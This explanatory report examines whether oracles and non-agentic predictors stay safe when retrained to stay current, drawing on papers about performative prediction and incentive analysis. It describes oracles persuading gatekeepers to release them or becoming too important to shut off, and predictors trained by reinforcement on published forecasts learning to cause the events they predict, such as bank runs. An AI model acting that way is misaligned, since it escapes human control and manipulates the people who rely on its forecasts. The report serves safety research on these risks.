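# Can oracles and non-agentic predictors stay safe while being kept up to date?

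## The argument that demand for current answers undoes the safety of predictors

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. It might still choose its answers to further a goal. A non-agentic predictor is meant to output probabilities without choosing them to bring anything about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of one such design, gives the example of a predictor that takes in the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability of 0.05.

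A common way to build such a predictor is offline training, in which developers train it on a fixed set of data collected beforehand. They then freeze it, so that its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change once people are using it. Freezing prevents the predictor from learning from the effects of its answers, but also from learning anything else. Its knowledge becomes more outdated the longer it stays in service, and customers who want predictions about next month may not want a predictor whose data is two years old.

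### Why a system that only answers looked safer

The hope that oracles could be safe goes back at least to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), whose *Thinking inside the box* examined an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why that restriction looked attractive. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and several religious groups each tried to build a safe autonomous AI, each would have to write its own values into the machine, and no two machines would agree. If the same groups tried to build a safe oracle, they would all want a system that stays in its box and answers accurately, so they would not have to settle ethics first. The box also closes off the physical routes by which a powerful system could escape, and the owners can add further controls, such as allowing only the answers "yes",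 "no" and "undetermined", or resetting the system after every run.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that oracles are strictly safer than AI systems without the restriction, but not particularly safe. A clever enough oracle could persuade people to release it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI in text conversations, persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to let him out. An oracle could also become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

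The fear that an oracle will talk its way out of confinement assumes that it wants to get out, and more recent work tries to prevent it from having such desires. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, observe that older proposals tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas their own design, Scientist AI, is supposed to make it very unlikely that the system develops preferences at all. The design relies on a rule they call consequence-invariance, under which training never favours a predictor for what its deployed answers cause. Most of the safety case therefore rests on the training procedure rather than on containment. This makes updating the predictor a safety question, since one obvious way to update it is to train it further.

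### A forecast that changes its event

Late on 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a large British mortgage bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. MacKinnon and Cumbers recount in *Introducing Economic Geography* that by early next morning account-holders were queuing outside its branches to withdraw their money, in the first run on a British bank since 1866. The BBC was reporting a fact, but a forecast can have the same effect. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), in material for that year's economics prize, describes how a rumour of coming withdrawals can become a self-fulfilling prophecy and in the worst case bring the bank down.

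A predictor in the broadcaster's place might publish an 80% probability that a certain bank will close within the week. Depositors who read this queue to withdraw their money, and the bank closes. The forecast then looks good, but perhaps only because people read it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the general phenomenon, calling a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists forecasts of inflation, which change what consumers buy, of crime, which change where police go, and of mortality, which change how people use healthcare. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. A doctor who learns that a patient is at high risk of an illness will try to prevent it, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats this as a case where influence is the whole purpose of predicting.

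A predictor has an incentive to use this influence only if something in training rewards it, and the usual candidate is the score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bank closes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it survives.

Turtel and colleagues, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained a language model to maximize the negative of this quantity. The formula doesn't account for why the bank closed, so a developer who rewards low Brier scores on published forecasts gives the same reward for predicting a collapse as for causing one. Everitt and colleagues, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), reach this result with formal diagrams of cause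 and incentive. In the standard set-up, a question-answering system has both an incentive and the ability to influence the world, for example by issuing a self-fulfilling prophecy. Armstrong and O'Rorke, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), proposed an early remedy, scoring the oracle only when a random "erasure event" has hidden its answer from everyone.

### The argument in five premises

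No single author seems to have published the whole argument, so this section reconstructs it from safety papers, papers on training forecasters, and an older literature on models that go out of date. Here, a released answer is a prediction that someone outside the training process reads and can act on.

1. The safety benefit of a non-agentic predictor depends on its never being rewarded for the effects of its answers.
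2. The world changes, so a frozen predictor loses accuracy.
3. Buyers pay for current answers.
4. The cheapest or best way to stay current is to train on how released answers turned out.
5. Developers will therefore train that way, and the safety benefit is lost.

Premise 1 comes from the people who propose such predictors. Bengio and colleagues raise the objection that using post-deployment outcomes as a training signal "would create optimization pressure to steer the world". They respond by forbidding the practice, which concedes that it would remove the benefit. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio develops the design, illustrates the worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to predict how Brazil will do. He can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game.

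Premise 2 rests on concept drift, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines as any change over time in P(X, y), the joint probability of the evidence X and the outcome y. That probability factors into P(X), how often each kind of evidence turns up, and P(y|X), how likely the outcome is given the evidence. In this report, "concept drift" means a change in P(y|X). In 2007, seeing no queue outside a bank was decent evidence that no run was under way. Once customers can withdraw everything by phone, it is much weaker evidence, and a predictor that learned the old connection will be too confident that no run is under way. Dai, Teehan and Ren found in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) that language models get worse at forecasting as their training data ages, even when the models can read recent news articles. They concluded that models need continuous updating.

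Premise 3 is a claim about markets, and the technical papers mostly assume it. Dai and colleagues, for instance, mention healthcare, finance and policymaking as fields where forecasting matters but don't elaborate.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating premise 4 explicitly in *FutureWorld*, which describes their system for training forecasting agents on live events. They want agents that predict, see what happened and update, so as to "remain aligned with evolving real-world dynamics", and they hold that a static collection of old questions cannot meet that need. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls using outcomes as rewards the most direct method in event forecasting. Xu et al. (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that events supply their own correct answers when they resolve. The method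 is therefore cheap in at least one respect, since the developer has no annotators to pay. These claims still fall somewhat short of premise 4, because it concerns answers that customers have read.

Premise 5 adds a prediction about how companies behave, which the reconstruction has to supply itself. The list also leaves out a further source of pressure: released answers can themselves make a predictor stale. If enough depositors start acting on its warnings, banks fail under conditions they used to survive, and to the developer this looks like ordinary drift. Perdomo and colleagues remark that people routinely retrain to deal with such shifts. But the retrained model changes behaviour again once it is in use, so, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, the developer soon faces the same problem and has to retrain again.

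### Four things called "updating"

Whether premise 4 is even plausible depends on what "staying current" involves, and engineers use the word "updating" for at least four different practices.

The mildest way to keep a predictor current is to freeze it and give it new documents. Software fetches the morning's news and places it in the input along with the question. The parameters stay the same from day to day, and since no training takes place, the predictor isn't rewarded for anything.

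In scheduled retraining, the developer repeats offline training at intervals, each time on a larger fixed record or on a sliding window of recent data. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) includes the sliding window among its responses to drift. Bengio and colleagues allow a version of scheduled retraining in which consequences that people observe after deployment must stay out of the current training run but may be added to the dataset for a later one. The later dataset will then contain some events that earlier answers helped to cause.

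Retraining on the scores of released answers, the practice Premise 4 describes, is different even if the developer does it just as rarely. The developer logs the predictor's answers to customers, waits for the outcomes, computes a Brier score for each answer, and adjusts the parameters to make answers like those that scored well more likely.

Online training continues during use, on results that arrive after the predictor has answered. In its classic form, the model learns from one example at a time, which *OML-AD* (2024) contrasts with training on one large batch. Han and colleagues run a daily version. At 20:00 their system collects a batch of questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will fall between 84 and 85°F. The agent searches the web at least once and gives a probability for each. At 20:30 the following evening, the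 software looks up the outcomes, attaches a reward to every stored attempt whose outcome it can find, and uses the completed attempts to update the parameters.

*FutureWorld* has the machinery that premise 4 describes, but it does not depend on the agent's answers influencing what happens. A forecast cannot change the temperature in Dallas, and the loop would run just as well if nobody read the answers. If the same machinery trained a product whose customers moved their savings on its advice, the reward would include the results of those decisions.

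The speed of updating is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A predictor could train online every minute on earthquakes and gain nothing from influence, because its answers don't affect earthquakes, whereas one that retrained once a year on a log of its published bank warnings would be rewarded for every bank run those warnings had started. The argument depends on retraining on the scores of released answers, however often that happens. Online training matters to it only when the incoming results are such scores. If fresh documents or scheduled retraining on a fixed record can keep customers satisfied, premise 4 is false and the conclusion does not follow.

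### Outcome labels and outcome gradients

Scheduled retraining can also seem unsafe, because the training data includes events that the predictor's earlier answers helped to cause. Much of the dispute is about whether this is enough to make retraining dangerous.

An outcome label is a record of what happened, which training uses as the correct answer. A released answer may or may not have affected it. An outcome gradient is a training update that credits a predictor for how its own released answers scored, including any effect they had on the event. ("Gradient" is the machine-learning term for the calculation that shows which way to adjust each parameter to improve the score.)

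In the bank example, the predictor published 0.8, depositors panicked and the bank closed. Suppose the developer now records that the bank closed after a published warning of 0.8, and trains a new predictor from scratch on the whole record. The old forecast influenced this label, since the bank might have survived without the warning. But the new predictor's outputs during training can't change what happened to that bank or cause another to close, so training doesn't reward it for influencing events. It may well learn that banks tend to close after published warnings, which is true and useful.

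Suppose instead that the developer takes the original predictor, looks up its answer in the log, computes the score of 0.04 and strengthens whatever produced that answer. The score was 0.04 partly because depositors queued outside the bank. If they had ignored the forecast and the bank had survived, the same answer would have scored 0.64. This update is an outcome gradient, and its size and direction depend on how readers responded to the forecast.

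People confuse the two procedures because the phrase "trained on outcomes" covers both. Turtel's group trained a model on outcome labels, using reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward. By Han and colleagues' count, the training set was more than 110,000 events from the betting market Polymarket that had already resolved. The model's practice answers could not have affected those events, so this training does not show premise 5 coming true, though it can sound that way. Han and colleagues object to it on grounds of performance, because an agent trained with evidence fixed in advance never learns to search for evidence in a live setting.

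Showing that no outcome gradient exists is not enough to establish that a predictor is safe. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone deliberately running a gradient through the effects of its answers. The model might search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. A model that had seen only historical data might generalise badly once deployed in a world it can affect. Developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating. Finally, selection could have the same effect as a gradient, either inside a laboratory that copies the best performers from a population of models, or in a market where customers leave the vendor whose published forecasts score worse. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this last route, since their rule also bars a developer from choosing among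 saved versions of a predictor by the errors each made after deployment.

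## How a predictor's influence on events enters its training

Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honest forecasting only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, a condition that published bank warnings break. Suppose an event has probability q no matter what anyone forecasts. A forecaster who reports p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The q(1 − q) term comes from the randomness of the event and nobody can reduce it, so reporting p = q gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Most work on such rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. McCarthy made the assumption explicit in 1956, writing that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where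 the principal is whoever asked for the forecast.

According to premise 1, a predictor loses its safety benefit once training rewards it for the effects of its answers. Whether training does this depends on how each update treats the recorded outcome. Two updates that start from the same score can push a forecast in opposite directions.

### Two updates from one score

Let f(p) be the probability of the event once readers have seen the forecast p. The expected Brier score is now

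L(p) = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

and both parts depend on p. A predictor can lower the second part by moving its forecast closer to the event's probability. It can lower the first part by publishing something that makes the event nearly certain to happen, or nearly certain not to, because near-certain events are easy to predict.

The fixed-outcome update takes the recorded outcomes as given and moves the forecast closer to them. Its gradient is 2(p − f(p)), which is positive when the forecast is too high and negative when it is too low. Training therefore stops where p = f(p). Such a forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people read it and react.

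The full-derivative update follows the whole change in L as p changes, including the change in the event. Differentiating L gives

L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

where f′(p) is the rate at which the event's probability rises with the forecast. The added term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), is the reward for influence. If readers don't react, f′(p) is zero and the two updates are identical. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the added term pushes forecasts above 0.5 upwards and forecasts below 0.5 downwards.

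A bank for which f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p has a 20% chance of closing if the predictor publishes a risk of zero, and an 80% chance if the predictor publishes a risk of 100%.

| Published forecast p | Resulting probability of closure f(p) | Expected Brier score L(p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The fixed-outcome update settles at 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast, which has the worst score in the table (0.25). The full-derivative update moves away from 0.5 in whichever direction it starts and ends at 0 or 1, with a score of 0.20. Both of those forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points but score better than the correct forecast of 0.5. The score is the same whether the predictor has pushed the bank towards survival or closure.

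This bank's depositors react strongly, but when reactions are weaker, the full-derivative update can settle on a forecast between 0 and 1 that is still more extreme than the true probability. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, a forecast of p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, so the self-consistent forecast is 0.75. The forecast with the lowest expected score is about 0.83, which makes the true probability about 0.77.

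Other strictly proper scoring rules have the same problem as the Brier score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every such rule has cases where the only self-consistent forecast is not the one with the best score, even if the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at 0 or 1. They also simulated the Brier score on questions with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

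Changing the scoring rule solves only part of the problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper rules can reward manipulation of a yes-or-no event and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this within the paper's model. Oesterheld's group showed that, for two outcomes and a known limit on influence, a rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistency. However, such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly, so a small error near 2/3 might be penalized far more heavily than the same error near 1/2. The group also proved that no proper rule can achieve this closeness for three or more outcomes.

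### Retraining after the world has drifted

Suppose banks start to hold more cash, and the 0.2 in the formula falls to 0.1. A frozen predictor keeps publishing 0.5, but the bank's true risk of closure is now 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. The predictor's average Brier score stays at 0.25, because a forecast of 0.5 gets that score whether the event happens or not. The developer would notice the drift only by comparing the forecasts with how often such banks closed.

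A developer who retrains on recent closures gets a predictor that publishes 0.4. This calms depositors a little, and the risk falls to 0.34. The next retrained predictor publishes 0.34, which lowers the risk to 0.304, and with further rounds both the forecast and the risk approach 0.25. Each lower forecast helps reduce the closures that follow it, but no round of training rewards a predictor for the reduction.

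Under the full-derivative update, the same drift leads to a published risk of 0. The bank then closes 10% of the time and the predictor scores 0.10, compared with 0.1875 for the self-consistent forecast of 0.25. The depositors would also be better off, although the forecast is false and the formula doesn't include their welfare. A developer who looked only at scores would see a larger gain from steering than before the drift.

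Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call the retraining procedure repeated risk minimization. Each round fits the best model to the data that resulted from using the previous model, then deploys the new one. A model is performatively stable if the procedure returns the same model again. For a single forecast under the Brier score, performative stability is the same as self-consistency.

In their convergence theorem, β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and ε limits how far a small change in the model can shift the data. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast under the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The bank has ε = 0.6, and the forecast's distance from the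 stable point of 0.25 shrank from 0.25 to 0.15 to 0.09.

If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the event never happens if the forecast is at least 1/2 and always happens if it is lower. This would be the case if a regulator rescued every bank whose published risk of failure was at least 50%, and all other banks failed. Repeated retraining would then make the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

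It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to real predictors, because large neural networks do not generally have a loss that is strongly convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. This procedure is similar to retraining a predictor on a schedule as its dataset grows.

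The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it excludes continuing drift. If the bank's baseline risk kept falling by one percentage point per round, each retrained forecast would eventually be about 2.5 points too high when issued, because depositors' reactions to the old forecasts amplify the lag.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a stable model can be from the model with the best possible score. The limit is proportional to ε, so the developer loses little by retraining in the ordinary way when influence is weak. For the bank, the limit is 1.2, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

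A stable forecast can still be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts bank runs. Readers react to its forecast, and the resulting probability of a run matches the forecast at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining ends at 0.1 if the first forecast was below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it was above. A predictor that ends at 0.9 keeps contributing to runs, even though training never rewarded it for causing them. The best expected Brier score in this example is 0.054, for a forecast of 1, which makes a run 94.6% likely. Fully optimizing the score would therefore mean forecasting 1 and making a run likely, whereas retraining leads to a high risk of a run only if the first forecast was too high.

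Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the danger comes from this freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers, which a capable system could learn to use for its own purposes. The Scientist AI proposal uses explicit rules to make the choice, rather than leaving it to the predictor.

### Why reinforcement learning on released forecasts credits influence

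A developer has a log of forecasts and outcomes but doesn't know f, so they cannot calculate either gradient from the formulas above. The training method determines which of the two updates the developer gets from the log.

In ordinary supervised training, software differentiates (p − y)² with respect to p, where y is the recorded outcome, 0 or 1. This gives 2(p − y), which averages to 2(p − f(p)), the fixed-outcome gradient. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this is still true when the predictor learns online from the outcomes of its own released forecasts. The calculation treats the recorded outcome as a constant, so the gradient leaves out the forecast's effect on the event. A developer could in principle retrain every night on yesterday's published forecasts without the gradient rewarding influence. Training on the results of released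 answers therefore doesn't satisfy premise 1 on its own.

Reinforcement learning uses the log differently. The model samples an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to give answers that received higher rewards than others. The method uses only the size of the reward and never differentiates the score with respect to the forecast. When the answer was public, the outcome that determined the reward came from f(p), so the average reward for publishing p is −L(p), which includes all of the forecast's influence.

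Suppose a predictor sometimes publishes 0.5 and sometimes 1 about banks like the original one, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Every forecast of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 1 scores 0 when the bank closes, which happens 80% of the time, and 1 when it survives, for an average of 0.20. Reinforcement learning makes the forecast of 1 more common because its average score is lower. Supervised training on the same log, with the same Brier score, pulls a forecast of 1 down because the gradient there averages 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. Only reinforcement learning rewards the predictor's influence.

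Treutlein and Hudson note that the same thing happens with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the expected reward of each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate. If the estimates come from released forecasts, Q-learning picks the forecast that scores best after readers have reacted to it.

The same algorithm removes this influence if nobody outside training sees the sampled answer. The outcome is then the same whichever answer the model samples, so f is flat and the model earns the highest average reward by giving the event's actual probability. This applies to Turtel's training on resolved Polymarket questions, and to FutureWorld as long as its forecasts don't affect the events.

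In an intermediate case, a developer samples several forecasts of one event, publishes one, and scores them all on what happened. Suppose the candidates are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the system publishes 1. The bank now has an 80% chance of closing, so the expected scores are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.20, where lower is better. The 0.8 forecast does best because it matches the risk created by publishing 1. If the system publishes 0.8 next time, the risk falls to 0.68, and repeating the comparison moves the forecasts back towards 0.5.

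Treutlein and Hudson's analysis of "no-regret" learning has the same structure. They compare a forecaster with rivals scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's answers produced. They show that the forecaster does as well as the best rival in the long run only if its prediction errors shrink toward zero.

Comparing candidates this way does not completely remove the reward for influence. In the example, the published forecast of 1 beat the candidate of 0.5 only because publishing it had made the event more likely. Had the system published 0.5, the candidate of 1 would have scored 0.50 and lost badly. The further a published answer is from the other candidates, the more it gains from its influence, and it gains almost nothing if they are all close together. If the developer also compares rewards between different questions, the full reward for influence returns, because published forecasts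 of 1 still average 0.20 and published forecasts of 0.5 average 0.25.

Freezing the predictor after training does not undo any of this. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that a frozen system receives no reward in use but still acts as if it were maximizing the reward it had in training. A bank predictor that had learned to publish 1 would keep publishing 1. They also treat an online stock-price predictor as having an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies whenever the label arrives after people have traded on the answer. This seems to contradict Treutlein and Hudson's finding that ordinary gradients on such labels lead to self-consistent forecasts.

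*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between hidden and revealed incentives, which resolves most of the disagreement. A learner has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve its score. The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The stock-price predictor has an incentive to influence prices under both supervised training and reinforcement learning on its released forecasts, but only the reinforcement learning reveals it.

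### Keeping the version that scored best in use

Choosing between training runs can bring back an incentive that each run keeps hidden. A company might train several predictors entirely offline, release them to different customers, and keep whichever had the best Brier score after six months. For the original bank, a version that always published 1 would beat one that published 0.5. Treutlein and Hudson warn that searching over training settings and judging them by total score during use would favour learning methods that optimize the forecast's effects as well as its accuracy.

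Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested selection of this kind in 2020, with small models in artificial environments. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. Their simplest test has two quantities to predict, both with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one quantity removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This makes the current prediction somewhat less accurate and the next one easier.

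They trained learners on this task with ordinary gradient descent, then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Learners almost never used the loophole without the outer loop, but often did with the outer loop and a large population. More frequent selection and larger populations both made use of the loophole more common, which is what one would expect if selection was copying the rare learners that had found it by chance.

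Their other small test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next one. The researchers set the learners to count only the current reward, which should have made them defect every time. Population-based training nevertheless produced persistent cooperation.

It did so even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon could not be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that selection also favored cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is therefore collecting the benefit. In support, they found that Q-learning without an outer loop could fail similarly. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting state.

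The experiment closest to a commercial product simulated news recommendation. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training, which selected among 20 learners by accuracy, raised accuracy faster than training without selection. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users more quickly towards a single type.

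The experiment shows that selecting learners on accuracy alone can increase how much their recommendations change users. It is not evidence about how strongly real recommendations change users, because the researchers built the environment so that recommendations would do so. The increase appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, and at lower accuracy the selected learners caused less change than the others. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong performers could exploit the incentive. If this carries over to larger models, it is a reason for concern about more capable predictors.

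Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't stay in one copy to benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the two small tests but failed in the recommendation experiment. It also requires copies that don't affect one another, which a vendor whose forecasts all concern one banking system doesn't have. They describe offline training as a common but potentially brittle way to hide these incentives from a learner, because developers who don't know what is hiding an incentive can reveal it by accident.

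A company that compares a few versions twice a year applies much weaker selection than these experiments did. Chance also makes differences between versions harder to detect. For the original bank, the 0.05 advantage of publishing 1 over publishing 0.5 would reach twice its standard error only after about 250 resolved forecasts.

Crude overconfidence would also show up in a version's scores on other questions. If a version publishes 1 for events that have a 50% chance regardless of the forecast, it scores 0.50, while an honest version scores 0.25. With the bank's numbers, always publishing 1 wins overall only if readers can influence more than five in six of the scored questions. A version that exaggerates only where readers react avoids that penalty, so it would win with a much smaller share of such questions. Bengio and colleagues would prevent this by choosing between saved versions using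 only measurements on the fixed training record.

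## What staleness costs and how developers have responded

A developer has a reason to train on the scores of released answers only if a frozen predictor loses enough accuracy to bother its customers and nothing simpler restores that accuracy. Premises 2 to 4 amount to the claim that both conditions hold.

### How fast accuracy falls

Dai and colleagues built a test called Daily Oracle to track how forecasting accuracy changes as a model ages. Each day their software picks six news articles, and a language model turns them into questions that nobody should have been able to answer with certainty before the articles appeared. One question was whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously for a bill that could ban TikTok. The researchers tested eight language models, without access to news, on 31,510 such questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.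 Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%.

These figures overstate what a frozen predictor loses through age. The models had trained on text from 2020 and 2021, so the early questions tested their memory of events, while the later ones tested their ability to forecast. Accuracy would drop after the training cutoff even if forecasting skill never declined. The important figure for premise 2 is how quickly accuracy falls after that cutoff. Dai and colleagues give the average yearly changes in accuracy before and after the cutoff for the five models whose makers state one.

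| Model | Stated end of training data | Yes-or-no, before | Yes-or-no, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.8% | −12.4% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.8% | −2.0% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.3% | −3.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | −2.0% | −6.5% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
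| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | −1.4% | −3.7% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

Accuracy fell after the end of training in all ten cases, but faster than before in only six. GPT-4 lost 18.5% a year on one kind of question and 2.0% on the other. It's hard to get a usable rate of decay from these results, and the periods after training were short, at only five months for Gemma. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the training cutoff its maker states, which could cover most of Gemma's five months.

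Part of the overall decline comes from models refusing to answer. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B often declined to predict the future, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer, which put both models below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Between 2020 and 2024, the yearly average accuracy of all eight models on yes-or-no questions fell by 11.9 percentage points, or by 9.5 points without those two.

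The questions may also have become harder. Every model's accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021, even though the models' training data ended at different times. Dai and colleagues suspect that common training collections contain less text from after that date than from before it. Gradually harder questions would produce a similar pattern, and the study has no human forecasters who answered throughout the five years and whose results could rule this out.

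### Some subjects barely go stale

A model that forecasts bank runs and one that tutors students in mathematics go out of date at different rates. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained small language models on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024, adding the snapshots one at a time and in order so that no model saw text from later months. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next piece of a text, and compared the results with those of a model trained on all the months together.

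The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with one of Li and colleagues' better methods. Each figure is the percentage by which the model's perplexity exceeded the yardstick's, converted from the logarithms they report.

| Kind of text | From around the end of training | From later months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General web pages | 2% | 17% |
| News sites | 0% | 10% |
| Wikipedia pages | 1% | 6% |
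| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | 8% | 17% |
| Documentation for PyTorch (released 2016) | 7% | 24% |
| Documentation for NumPy (released 1995) | 4% | 4% |
| Mathematics answers | −2% | −2% |

The right-hand column averages over all later months, up to eleven years ahead, so its figures are not yearly rates. The differences between subjects are large. A model that had never seen recent mathematics answers did as well on them as one that had, while documentation for PyTorch, a young software library, became much harder to predict. Forecasts of politics and markets presumably go stale more like PyTorch documentation than like mathematics answers, although Li and colleagues didn't test forecasting. They had tried to measure accuracy instead of perplexity but found the results too noisy. As Dai and colleagues point out, a model can get worse at predicting the wording of new text without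 getting worse at predicting events.

*TiC-LM* also compares the computation needed for two ways of keeping a model up to date. The first was to train a new model from scratch roughly every two years, which took seven models and 1.16 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The second was to update a single model every month, using half new text and half text from earlier months, while gradually reducing the size of the adjustments. On general web pages, the monthly updates matched the repeated retraining with 2.6 times less computation. The older text was necessary because models trained only on each new month got noticeably worse at the earlier ones. Retraining from scratch still did better on some subjects, including NumPy.

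All of this training uses text that people put on the web, and none of it scores a forecast. A developer can therefore refresh a model's knowledge every month without an outcome gradient. This means the drawbacks of a stale model aren't enough on their own to support premise 4. Its defenders need to identify some benefit of training on released answers that monthly training on web text doesn't provide.

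### How much current news restores

Current news gives a frozen model facts it lacks, but helps with concept drift only if an article explains what has changed. Dai and colleagues used a keyword search to find articles published before each event, and gave models up to five per question, each cut to 512 words. Mixtral became clearly more accurate when it could use articles published closer to the event. When the researchers allowed no articles after a fixed date, accuracy dropped immediately after that date. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. Fresh articles made both models more accurate, but their accuracy still trended downward over time.

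The researchers then gave each model the article the question came from, so it only had to find the answer in the text. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did slightly worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues blame outdated internal representations and recommend continued training on text, like the monthly updates in *TiC-LM*. This decline is the best evidence that search can't fully replace updating, though more confusing wording in the later questions could also explain it.

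Five truncated articles are also a poor substitute for what forecasting agents now read. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking the system built by FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had divided the work among three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

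Tournaments give a rough idea of how a fixed model with better search performs as it ages. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to both people and bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of a bot that combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with AskNews, a news search service. It came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. Among entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, it came 37th of 51 and then 23rd of 42. The bot therefore placed higher even though its model was a season older. The questions and rivals were different, and its makers may have improved its instructions, so these results don't prove that the model's forecasts got no worse. But any decline was too small to show up against the ordinary differences between two contests.

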